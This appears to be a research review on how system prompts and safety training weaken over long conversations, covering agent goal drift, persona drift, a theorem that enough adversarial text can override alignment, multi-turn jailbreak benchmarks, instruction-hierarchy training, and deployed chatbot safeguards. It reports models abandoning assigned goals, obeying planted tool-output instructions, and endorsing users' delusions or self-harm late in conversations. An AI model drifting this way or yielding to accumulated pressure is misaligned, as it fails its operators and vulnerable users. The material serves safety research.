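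The drift score measures how much the pressure reduces the share of an agent's budget invested in line with its goal. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. When a plain system prompt asked for maximum profit, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 after 30 steps. Adding to the prompt that profit was the agent's "one and only goal" almost eliminated the drift. An unclear prompt can therefore produce a high drift score even if the prompt's influence hasn't faded over time.

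In a harder test, agents were told to pursue profit temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. Most models became worse at switching back as the temporary phase got longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, or about 18,000 tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after about 90,000 tokens. But in the hardest version it often failed to sell the stocks it already held, with a drift score of 0.72 for inaction.

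Arike and colleagues then tested whether distance from the system prompt caused the drift. They replaced the temporary phase with a single token repeated to the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they instead kept the user's messages and replaced the agent's replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of replaced replies. This suggests that agents were copying the pattern of their earlier replies, though most of the correlations behind this comparison weren't statistically significant. A long run of one token may also be easier to ignore than real text.

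### Newer agents and inherited drift

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the stock-trading test on newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. With an explicit system prompt, these models showed practically no drift over 30 steps of pressure.

These models did worse when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini generally moved further from the goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually recognised the right goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently, and only GPT-5.1 did so after a longer run with a change of goal. In a second environment, where agents ordered patients in an emergency room queue, most models recovered well, so the effect depends heavily on the task.

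Another experiment closely resembles the French and Spanish comparison in the introduction. Menon and colleagues replaced the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps and kept the rest of the conversation. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently pursued the old goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and Claude with reasoning usually did too. For the models that didn't switch, the record of their own earlier actions outweighed the current system prompt, although they were also receiving new messages in favor of the old goal.

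How well a model follows its system prompt in a short test doesn't reliably predict how well it resists drift. Gemini usually followed the user when the user directly contradicted the system prompt, yet it resisted indirect pressure and switched goals correctly. Qwen3 followed the system prompt more often than Gemini under direct contradiction but was among the models most prone to inherited drift.

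### Does drift level off?

*Drift No More?* reports that drift levels off, but its evidence comes from short conversations. In one test, three open models had to write three bullet points in an academic tone while the user increasingly asked for a conversational style. The gap between each model's predictions and those of GPT-4.1 fluctuated over eight turns without growing steadily. Simulated customer conversations gave similar results. Reminders of the goal usually reduced the gap, though it sometimes widened again later.

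The evidence for a pull back towards a stable level comes from a fitted line that relates each change in the gap to the gap's current size. In series of only about ten turns, such a line tends to slope downwards even if nothing pulls the gap back. Tanner also points out that a stable gap can be a bad one. Some of the gap exists because a small Llama model differs from GPT-4.1, whether or not it follows the instruction.

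Tests that hold length constant give better evidence that extra turns alone do limited damage. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) compared conversations in which the user's request kept changing with equally long ones in which the user stated the final request first and then only confirmed it. Models scored 0.469 with changing requests and 0.734 with confirmations, against 0.778 in a single turn. The extra turns therefore lowered the score by about 0.04, and the changes lowered it by a further 0.27. However, the test used user requests rather than system prompts, and the user repeatedly confirmed that nothing had changed.

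*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied a persona that comes from training rather than from a system prompt. A model may say in a fresh chat that it has no favourite programming language, but choose Python after a long coding session. The researchers copied real sessions at several points, asked such questions in the copies, and compared the answers with those given after meaningless filler of the same length. In 17 of 23 models, the usual assistant manner weakened by at least 0.3 points on a 0-to-3 scale.

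Across 57 sessions, the change appeared by the first of ten checkpoints and then shrank slightly. Filler of the same length had a different effect, so the content of the session must account for the difference. Compaction, which shortens the conversation to free up space, didn't reliably reset the persona. A reminder of about 78 tokens restored it in nearly all models, but in a separate test of output formats, a placebo exchange worked just as well.

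In September 2026, Ding and colleagues added newer models. Claude Opus 5 drifted most (1.2 points), Claude Fable 5.1 drifted less, and GPT-6 hardly drifted. The size of these effects depends on which model judges the answers. In a check with five judges, even the direction of the average change depended on the judge. Giving an opinion about Python isn't a safety failure, so the results don't show that a model that drifts would be more willing to help with something dangerous.

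### A changed first word at 155,000 tokens

Average scores can miss small changes. Tanner tested Ada, an agent whose personality comes from a 4,200-token description in the system prompt of a Claude Sonnet model. In a short context, Ada began all 50 answers to each of two questions about its identity with "I". Without the description, the model began them all with "This". With 155,000 tokens of context, Ada also began its answers with "This", as if the description were missing. Tanner still gave Ada's answers full marks for quality at every context length.

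This looks like an early warning of drift that ordinary quality checks miss, but the evidence is weak. Tanner both created the agent and scored it, and the 155,000 tokens were one block of bureaucratic text repeated. When Tanner later used varied text up to 150,000 tokens, another measure, the distance between Ada's answers to different questions, didn't change, so Tanner attributes its earlier change to repetition, not length. Tanner has not repeated the first-word test with varied text.

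The result with varied text doesn't prove that the description kept working, either. The distances were already at their maximum both with and without the description, so they could have stayed there even if the description had lost all its influence. A better test would compare Ada's answers after 150,000 tokens of varied text with those of the same model without the description.

After ten turns of sycophantic pressure had suppressed Ada's usual way of answering, Tanner reinserted the whole description once, but this brought no measurable recovery. A much shorter reminder had worked in Ding and colleagues' coding sessions. Tanner didn't test any other inserted text, so the failure may come from this description or from the difficulty of undoing ten turns with a single message.

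## Adversarial context that comes after a safety instruction

In most of the conversations above, the user wasn't trying to defeat the system prompt, although Li and colleagues' chatbot still adopted the other speaker's instruction. A user who wants a forbidden answer can choose every message for that purpose. Resistance then depends much more on whether the safety instruction can outweigh or outrank what the user adds than on how far back it appears.

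### A model as a mixture of behaviours

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain conditions no fixed opening is enough. They apply the reasoning of the Wikipedia and Reddit example to good and bad behaviour. The proof has three main premises:

1. The model's probability for any text *s* is a weighted average of an ill-behaved component $P_-$, with weight *w*, and a well-behaved component $P_+$:

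$$P(s)=w\,P_-(s)+(1-w)\,P_+(s)$$

2. The ill-behaved component stays bad after any prompt. Each sentence has a behaviour score between −1 and 1, and this component's average score must always be at or below some negative number.
3. The components stay distinguishable. On average, the logarithm of how much likelier a sentence from the ill-behaved component is under that component than under the other must exceed some β above zero, however much text comes before.

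The first premise is easy to satisfy, since anyone can sort the sources of a model's training data into two groups. The other two do most of the work. Each sentence typical of the ill-behaved component multiplies the odds in its favour by about $e^{\beta}$, so a prompt of the following number of sentences is enough to make the whole model behave almost as badly as that component:

$$n=\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{w}+\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\ln 4\right)$$

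Here ε is the remaining difference in behaviour. If training makes the bad component a thousand times rarer, the bracketed term grows by only 6.9, because the required length depends on the logarithm of *w*. A safety instruction at the start raises the required length roughly in proportion to its own length. Generating *k* replies and keeping the best-behaved one adds only $\ln(k)/\beta$ sentences.

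In a conversation, the model's replies also count as evidence. A refusal is typical of the well-behaved component, so it makes the next refusal more likely. The user then has to write more adversarial text, in proportion to how much the model has written.

### The odds over a conversation

Suppose a system prompt sets the odds at 999 to 1 in favour of safe behaviour, and each user message is three times as likely in an unsafe conversation as in a safe one. After *n* messages, the odds are

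$$\frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{unsafe})}=\frac{999}{3^{n}}$$

The probability of safe behaviour is 97% after three messages, 80% after five, 31% after seven and 2% after ten. A second, independent instruction of equal strength would square the starting odds of safe behaviour, raising them to 998,001 to 1. The user would then need 13 messages instead of 7 to make unsafe behaviour more likely than safe.

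Now suppose the model refuses each time, and each refusal is twice as likely in a safe conversation. The user then needs 16 messages. If each refusal were three times as likely, it would exactly cancel the next message, and the odds before each reply would stay at 333 to 1. The user would have to write longer or more persuasive messages to make progress.

### Doubts about the premises

Nobody can extract the two components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues finetuned a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat to show the opposite of agreeableness and used it in place of the ill-behaved component. The original chatbot's behaviour changed after it was given about three sentences of text from this copy, close to the length they had estimated from the model's predictions. Adding the default safety prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

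Real text may be much stronger evidence than the invented messages above. One estimate of β was 20, which would mean a single sentence multiplies the odds by nearly 500 million. β was about five times smaller in the model before safety training. Wolf and colleagues suggest that such training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out with a prompt. These results come from two personality and opinion traits in one family of 2023 models, and the hostile text came from a model trained to produce it.

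Wolf and colleagues describe their result as covering any behaviour that a model has some chance of showing, but the second premise of their proof is more demanding. It requires the model to contain a component that keeps behaving badly after every possible prompt, including a prompt that tells it to stop. Every language model gives a tiny probability to harmful sentences, and could occasionally produce one by chance without containing such a component.

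The largest doubt is whether a user's message counts as evidence about how the assistant should behave. In the simple calculation, a sentence changes the odds in the same way whoever wrote it. But chat models receive markers that separate the system prompt from the user's messages, so a model could learn to treat a hostile message as evidence only about the user. Such a message would be equally likely under both components and would leave the odds unchanged. The theorem would still be valid, but its third premise would be false for text in the user's position. Castillo and colleagues try to achieve the same result through the model's design, with a separate control channel.

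### Examples as evidence and steering as a prior

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested how such odds change in real models. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say various statements, after up to 128 earlier exchanges in which the assistant had answered like a certain persona, such as a narcissist. They also pushed the model's internal activity towards or away from the persona, a method called activation steering. Their formula for the odds that the model takes on the persona is

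$$\ln(\text{odds})=a\,m+b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here *N* is the number of examples, *m* is the strength of the steering, and *b* is the log-odds with no examples or steering. The constants *a*, *b*, γ and α come from fitting the formula to the model's behaviour. Examples therefore act as accumulating evidence, while activation steering acts as a prior that adds the same amount to the log-odds however long the text is.

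Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on steering strengths they had left out of the fit, and its predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. It also predicted how many examples the persona needed to take over, with a correlation of 0.97. As in the worked example, behaviour changes little at first, then shifts quite suddenly. A model could therefore pass a short test that ends just before the point where it stops being safe.

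But the results don't fit a constant likelihood ratio. The exponent 1 − α is below one, so each further example adds less than the one before. If evidence grew with the square root of the number of messages, the user in the example would need 40 messages instead of 7. If the starting odds were also squared, the user would need 159 instead of 13. Strengthening the opening would then help much more than the constant-ratio calculation suggests, though some finite number of messages would still outweigh it. Wolf and colleagues also allow for a version of their theorem in which β shrinks as the prompt gets longer.

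In this account, a system prompt is evidence, like the user's messages, because both are text. Bigelow and colleagues tested examples against activation steering, not a system prompt. They tested only choices between two behaviours, mostly in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and fitted the formula to average behaviour. Steering had no clear effect in some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct.

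*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) found that a similar law predicts when examples in the text bring back behaviour that finetuning had suppressed. This supports the idea that safety training often makes a behaviour unlikely without removing it.

### What a safety prompt changes

A system prompt could make a model better at recognising dangerous requests, or simply quicker to refuse. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separate these effects in 13 models with a method from psychology called signal detection theory. Let *H* be the share of unsafe requests the model refuses and *F* the share of safe requests it refuses. Then

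$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\,[\,z(H)+z(F)\,]$$

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A higher *d′* means that the model separates safe from unsafe requests better. A lower *c* means that it refuses more of both.

Gupta and Tanwisuth compared eight kinds of system prompt, including ones that prioritise answering, refusing or asking for clarification. The kind of prompt explained 29% of the variation in *c* that other factors left unexplained, but 8% of the corresponding variation in *d′*. In every model, *c* was lower with prompts that prioritise refusing (0.30 on average) than with prompts that prioritise answering (0.55). For a model with a *d′* of 2.4, lowering *c* from 0.55 to 0.30 would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of safe ones from 4.0% to 6.7%. Clearer wording also made models more willing to refuse, without reliably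 improving their ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones.

In these tests, a safety prompt acts much like a change in the starting odds. That fits the mixture account, but the experiment didn't include users building up pressure over several turns. The evidence on leading models is also limited, because Gupta and Tanwisuth tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 requests each.

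### Training models to rank instructions

The main reply to Wolf and colleagues is that developers can train a chat model to follow an *instruction hierarchy*, an order of priority among the sources of its instructions, so that the system prompt outranks a user's message. OpenAI ranks system messages first, then messages from the application's developer, then the user's, then the output of tools such as web search. If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, the model should refuse.

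Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the rule with sets of acceptable replies. Let $B_{i-1}$ be the replies that all higher-ranking sources allow, and $C_i$ those that the next source allows. Then

$$B_i=\begin{cases}B_{i-1}\cap C_i & \text{if the two sets overlap}\\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A lower-ranking instruction can further restrict which replies are allowed, but it can't permit one that a higher-ranking source has excluded. Adding more hostile messages doesn't give them more authority. If the model weighed messages as evidence instead, enough of them would always outweigh the safety instruction.

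Training has to teach the model to apply the rule even when other messages try to make it break the rule. Guo and colleagues at OpenAI start with a simple high-priority instruction, such as a ban on certain words. A second model writes a lower-priority message meant to make the first model violate that instruction, and refines the message by testing it on the first model's current version. A short program checks the reply, and reinforcement learning rewards the first model for obeying the higher-priority instruction. The tasks are easy apart from the conflict, so failures mostly come from ranking the instructions incorrectly.

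Guo and colleagues use programs as graders because language models can be poor judges of these conflicts. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) reports that judge models tended to prefer replies that followed the user and broke the system prompt. On one set of such conflicts, most of the judges did significantly worse than random guessing. A developer who used such a judge to reward a model could train that model to ignore the hierarchy.

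*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes another approach, in which half of the user prompts in training conflict with the system prompt. The model has to reason about how the two relate, reject whatever conflicts in the user prompt and still help with the rest.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini with their method and compared it with the original:

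| Test | GPT-5-Mini | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed the higher-ranking instruction, average of 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Multi-turn conflicts, system against user | 84% | 95% |
| Multi-turn conflicts, system against developer | 86% | 86% |
| Unsafe behaviour with a safety policy in the system prompt | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Tasks on which human attackers succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Success per human attempt | 1.5% | 0.4% |
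| Chat replies preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |

Unsafe behaviour fell even though the training tasks contained no judgements about dangerous content. The model had learned to respect high-ranking rules in general and applied this to a safety policy. It remained about as helpful on these sensitive requests. Some training tasks prevent over-refusal, for example by stating that a password isn't confidential and penalising the model for withholding it. Without those tasks, the score for handling harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%.

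The human attackers were 127 paid workers who could refine their messages and earned bounties for success. They averaged 52 attempts per task against the trained model, compared with 33 against the original, and still succeeded less often. A monitor that checked the model's replies reduced their success rate further, to 7.1%.

However, when Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model against a fixed copy of the improved model, the attacker's success rate rose steadily during training. Hierarchy training therefore seems to reduce, but not eliminate, how much user text can shift the model. It also can't help when an attacker writes the start of the reply, as in the prefilling tests, because the hostile text then appears as the model's own words.

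Repeating the higher-ranking instruction after the user's message made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly less capable. After training, such additions improved robustness little and reduced capability more than they had in the original model, and some made both worse. Reminders may therefore be most useful for models that don't yet rank instructions reliably.

### How reliably current models follow the ranking

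A year before this training result, *Control Illusion* (2025) reported that models were inconsistent even in simple conflicts, such as when the system prompt required English and the user demanded French. Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, looked for the cause inside the network. Models detected conflicts between the system prompt and the user more strongly than conflicts involving social cues, such as an appeal to an expert or to majority opinion, but they resolved only the social conflicts consistently. This means that models can't be disobeying the system prompt simply because they fail to detect the conflict.

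Newer models often do much better. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), from the AI security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions. In some tests, a user's request conflicts with the system prompt. In others, an instruction in a web page, email or other tool output conflicts with the user's task. The table shows how often selected models obeyed the higher-ranking source.

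| Model | System prompt over user | User over tool output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

Claude Opus 4.6 followed none of the instructions planted in tool outputs across five runs. This is hard to explain if a model treats all text as the same kind of evidence, but Qwen3's result is close to what that assumption predicts. The mixture account may therefore describe some models well and others badly, depending on their training.

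Compliance also varied by type of rule. Models stayed within permitted topics 97.1% of the time, but followed a ban on using any tools only 53.2% of the time. A developer can't assume that a model that follows one part of a system prompt will follow the rest.

Stronger wording helped, as the mixture account predicts. On a matched set of direct conflicts, average compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2% when the system prompt also told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule. Compliance fell to 85.0% when the prompt additionally required a specific refusal. However, replies that kept the rule but didn't give that refusal counted as failures, so models may not have broken the original rule more often.

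Each of these tests uses a single user message from a fixed template, so they measure whether a model ranks its instructions correctly when it first meets a conflict. A persistent user could still succeed where a single message fails. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) introduced a test that comes closer to measuring accumulated pressure. Its 504 distractor cases surround the system prompt's rules with demonstrations of unrelated tasks, and half of the cases spread the demonstrations over several turns. Guo and colleagues' training raised GPT-5-Mini's score on these cases from 88% to 95%.

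A model that is better at following users may also be worse at resisting them. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026) tested 16 models that accept both images and text. In the Qwen3-VL family, adherence to the system message when the user's request conflicted with it fell from 19.1% in the 2-billion-parameter model to 8.4% in the 32-billion-parameter one. Having to follow a system message also reduced task accuracy, even for Claude Opus 4.7, one of the stronger models, which fell from 83.1 to 52.4.

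### One turn or several

If hostile messages accumulate as evidence, the same harmful aim should succeed more often over several turns than in one. *MultiBreak* (2026) tests the same set of harmful aims both ways and finds this pattern. In the five categories where single-turn attempts succeeded least, six-turn conversations increased success by up to 44.8%. That figure overstates the typical effect because these categories had the most room to rise.

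Extra turns also give an attacker more chances to adapt. *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out that multi-turn attacks may succeed more often because they involve more attempts, not because of the conversation itself. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) notes that multi-turn attacks can be compressed into a single message, which suggests that the content matters more than the division into turns. A fair comparison of single-turn and multi-turn attacks would hold the content and the number of attempts constant.

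*SafeMT* (2025) tested models that accept images on dialogues of different lengths. Harmful responses generally became more common with more turns. But Gemma 3 was already much less safe in a two-turn dialogue than on a single prompt, and two turns are too few for a safety instruction to fade. Reminders of the safety policy during the dialogue helped.

Single-turn scores are only a rough guide to how a model will behave in conversation. In *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), models' average single-turn and multi-turn scores had a rank correlation of 0.73. GLM-4-32B rose from sixth on single requests to first in conversations, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third to eighth. The two sets of requests don't match, so some of these changes may reflect differences in topic rather than the number of turns.

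Developers' own tests of recent models show the same split. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 over several turns. Safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's own chatbot improved its handling of harmful requests in both single-turn and multi-turn tests, and Anthropic reports the same benefit for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from real use and from human attackers, including cases where the danger becomes apparent only from the wider context. These comparisons between models show that multi-turn safety can improve. Anthropic's results also show that a system prompt can still help after the first turn, but they don't measure how many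 hostile turns the prompt can withstand.

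## Safeguards in long conversations with deployed chatbots

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations with people in distress, who aren't trying to defeat them. OpenAI wrote that the safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "as the back-and-forth grows, parts of the model's safety training may degrade." In its example, ChatGPT correctly points to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but after many messages gives an answer that violates its safeguards.

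OpenAI describes this as a problem with the model's training, not a forgotten system prompt. A conversation doesn't change a model's weights, so the training itself can't wear off, but how strongly it affects the next reply can change with the context. OpenAI doesn't give a failure rate, the length at which the problem starts, or a cause. Its description is consistent with decay, but also with the user's messages or the model's own earlier replies overriding the training.

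The statement came after a teenager's suicide, which led to a lawsuit against OpenAI. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*, a news article that aggregoctt reposted, includes one allegation that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with the teenager, six times as often as he did. Even if the count is right, it doesn't show that safeguards weakened as the conversations got longer, because it doesn't separate early messages from late ones, or hotline referrals from harmful replies.

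### What OpenAI changed and measured

In September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system decides message by message and can switch models in the middle of a chat, but only temporarily (quoted in Willison, 2025). Because the system reassesses each message, it doesn't depend on an early instruction staying effective. But if the second model reads the whole conversation, it also inherits any problems in it. Menon and colleagues' stock-trading agents often failed to recover from another model's drift.

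OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an update to the default model on 3 October. OpenAI published the results later that month in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It built a new test of long conversations from real-world scenarios, chosen because the model was more likely to fail in them. In these conversations, users ask for instructions for self-harm or suicide. OpenAI estimates that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" and reports that safety held up better in longer conversations than before.

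Ordinary conversations should go wrong less often than these. The figure is hard to interpret, though, because OpenAI doesn't say how long the conversations were or whether it counted single replies or whole conversations. If it counted replies, and failures were independent, a user who made 20 such requests at 95% reliability would have a 64% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. If it counted whole conversations, about one in 20 such conversations would fail.

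OpenAI also chose the conversations, wrote the rules and did the scoring. But outside clinicians compared replies about self-harm and suicide, and found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. OpenAI doesn't break this result down by conversation length, and the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time across all the topics they rated. *AI craziness mitigation efforts*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, questions another of the automated scores. The new model's compliance on severe mental health symptoms rose from 27% to 92%, a jump so large that the commentator suspects OpenAI had fitted the model to the test.

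OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) addresses a different weakness, in which the model makes too little use of warning signs from earlier in a long conversation. For example, an ordinary question about medication can be dangerous if the user talked about suicide an hour earlier. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to use such context and added *safety summaries*, short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. A separate model writes these notes, and ChatGPT uses them, including in later conversations, only when they are relevant to a serious risk.

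In OpenAI's internal tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI doesn't publish the starting rates, so 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The figures also don't separate the effect of the summaries from that of the new training. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, and users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary chats with and without them.

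### Reminders in mid-conversation

Anthropic repeats instructions to the model during long conversations. The prompts for two 2025 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, include the sentence "Claude may forget its instructions over long conversations" (Anthropic, *System prompts*). Anthropic therefore sometimes adds text called the *long-conversation reminder* to the end of the user's message. The model should follow the reminder where it is relevant and otherwise carry on as normal. Anthropic was still using the reminder in November 2026, according to its *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026).

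A reminder puts the instruction right before the reply it is meant to influence. Suppose a conversation has reached 100,000 tokens, including a 4,000-token system prompt and a 400-token reminder. If the model attended equally to every token, the system prompt would get 4% of the attention and the reminder only 0.4%. The reminder's benefit must therefore come mostly from its position, since models tend to attend more to recent text. This benefit can be large. In tests by Robinette and colleagues, repeating a style rule restored most of the lost compliance.

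A reminder can repeat the instruction in full or only refer back to it. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* compares the two in simulated conversations, using either the whole persona description or a short request to remember the persona given in the system prompt. The short request takes up less room, but it can work only if the model still uses the original description.

Placing the reminder in the user's message also means users could forge one. Anthropic tells Claude that genuine reminders never loosen its restrictions and that it should be cautious about tagged text in the user's turn. If Claude follows these instructions, a forged reminder can make it stricter but not more permissive.

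Developers who build on Claude can now insert system messages partway through a conversation, using a channel that users can't write to. According to Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes*, these messages take priority over the user's messages and earlier system messages. A developer can also limit a reminder to one turn so that old copies don't pile up. However, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 may ignore a system message that comes directly after a tool's output, because their training makes them treat instructions in that position as suspect. Pydantic, which makes software for building agents, calls the problem that reminders address "instruction fade" in its documentation and offers reminders on a fixed schedule or in response to a chosen condition.

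Users objected to what Anthropic's reminder contained and to being able to see it. In *The Long Conversation Problem*, Fitzgerald quotes instructions for Claude to avoid praise, examine the user's ideas critically and watch for signs of mania or psychosis. Users could read these instructions in the model's displayed reasoning, and some felt watched. One complained that every long conversation had turned into a discussion of the reminders. The article is an opinion piece and doesn't measure how common such reactions were.

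The passage about mania and psychosis also appears almost word for word in the system prompts of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, so for those models the reminder repeated an instruction that had applied from the first message. A sudden change of tone could mean that the model had drifted from the instruction, or that repetition had made the model give it too much weight. Fitzgerald would remove the reminder and build safety into training, but OpenAI says trained behaviour can also weaken as conversations get longer.

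*AI craziness mitigation efforts* argues that inserting such reminders won't work, damages trust and may be unpleasant for the model. These objections come largely from what Claude said when asked about the practice, which is weak evidence of what the reminders do. The commentator would rather end a suspicious chat or use a separate classifier to look for danger.

### Drift from the assistant persona

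If trained behaviour can weaken during a conversation, researchers should be able to observe the change inside the model. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this change in three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered the same questions as itself and in 275 roles, such as ghost, bard or consultant. The researchers averaged the model's internal activity for each role, then subtracted the average over all roles from the average for the model's default character, the helpful assistant. The result is a direction called the Assistant Axis, and a hidden state's position along it shows how assistant-like the model is at that moment.

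Leading models then played users in 100 conversations of each kind, each up to 15 turns long. The tested models had no system prompt, so any drift was a departure from their training. They stayed close to the assistant persona when helping with code or writing, but drifted far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. This happened in all three tested models, whichever model played the user.

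Length alone doesn't explain this, since the coding conversations had the same limit of 15 turns. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, so the position depended more on what the user had just written than on the model's previous position. But a user's latest message also depends on the conversation so far.

Drift can also reverse. In one conversation, Qwen was told in the first message to play a broker of inside information, and it gave unethical advice. After several ordinary requests for explanations, it moved back towards the assistant persona and refused the next harmful request in half of the runs.

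To test whether distance from the assistant persona makes harm more likely, Lu and colleagues had the models play a role in one turn and asked a harmful question in the next. Models further from the assistant persona gave more harmful answers, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The role itself also mattered, since models playing a demon gave more harmful answers than models playing an angel, though the two roles are about equally far from the assistant.

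The researchers then limited the drift with a method they call activation capping. At selected layers, it changes the hidden state *h* as follows:

$$h\;\leftarrow\;h-v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\;0)$$

Here *v* is the Assistant Axis, $\langle h,v\rangle$ is the position of the state *h* along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If *v* has length one and τ is 5, a state at position 3 moves up to 5, and a state at 7 doesn't change. Lu and colleagues set τ close to the assistant's typical position and applied the rule at every token, so it doesn't weaken as the conversation gets longer.

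Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama on 1,100 prompts that tell the model to play a harmful character. It did not lower overall performance on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. Without capping, the harmful-character prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so roughly a quarter to a third would still succeed with capping. The researchers chose the best of many settings using these same tests, so the result may look slightly better than it would on new ones.

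These figures come from single prompts. The evidence for long conversations is a handful of replayed examples, with the user's messages kept fixed. In one, Qwen increasingly encouraged a user's belief that they had awakened an AI, but with capping it responded with suitable doubt. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, but with capping it recognised the distress and suggested talking to other people. Capping needs access to the model's internals, and Lu and colleagues haven't tested it on leading commercial models or on models that reason before answering.

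### Independent tests of long conversations

*DelusionEval* (2026) tested several models on 677 real conversation histories totalling 12,591 turns, and used another model to check the replies for behaviours linked to delusional spirals. Several of these behaviours became more common as the models received more of the history. This is the closest independent counterpart to OpenAI's statement, but it doesn't isolate the effect of length, because a longer history usually also contains more delusional material for the model to agree with.

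Other researchers write or simulate the user's side to get more control. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) gave fifteen models the same script of 30 messages, in which a user gradually moves from mild odd experiences to psychotic ideas. A fixed script makes the models comparable, though a real user would respond to what the model says. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) used a second model to simulate 30 different users over 16 turns, each with and without delusions. It compared a prefix, in the form of a safety prompt that stays at the start, with repeated checks that make the chatbot assess the user or summarise the conversation before every reply.

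*AI Psychosis* (2026) simulates users based on old Reddit posts and tracks how much delusion-related language appears. According to the paper, this score may partly reflect the topics of the forums the posts came from, and it doesn't measure what anyone believes.

*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) tests the situation that OpenAI's safety summaries address. Six recent models received the same warning signs either scattered over a conversation or together in one message. The study compares their responses using Cliff's delta, which is 0 when neither condition tends to score higher and 1 or −1 when one always does. Delta was 0.35 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.09 for Claude Sonnet 5. When the single message consisted of the scattered messages joined word for word, the values were 0.32 and 0.05. Differences in wording can therefore explain only a small part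 of the effect for Opus 5. For Sonnet 5, they might explain almost half of a much smaller effect, but that change is within the margin of error.
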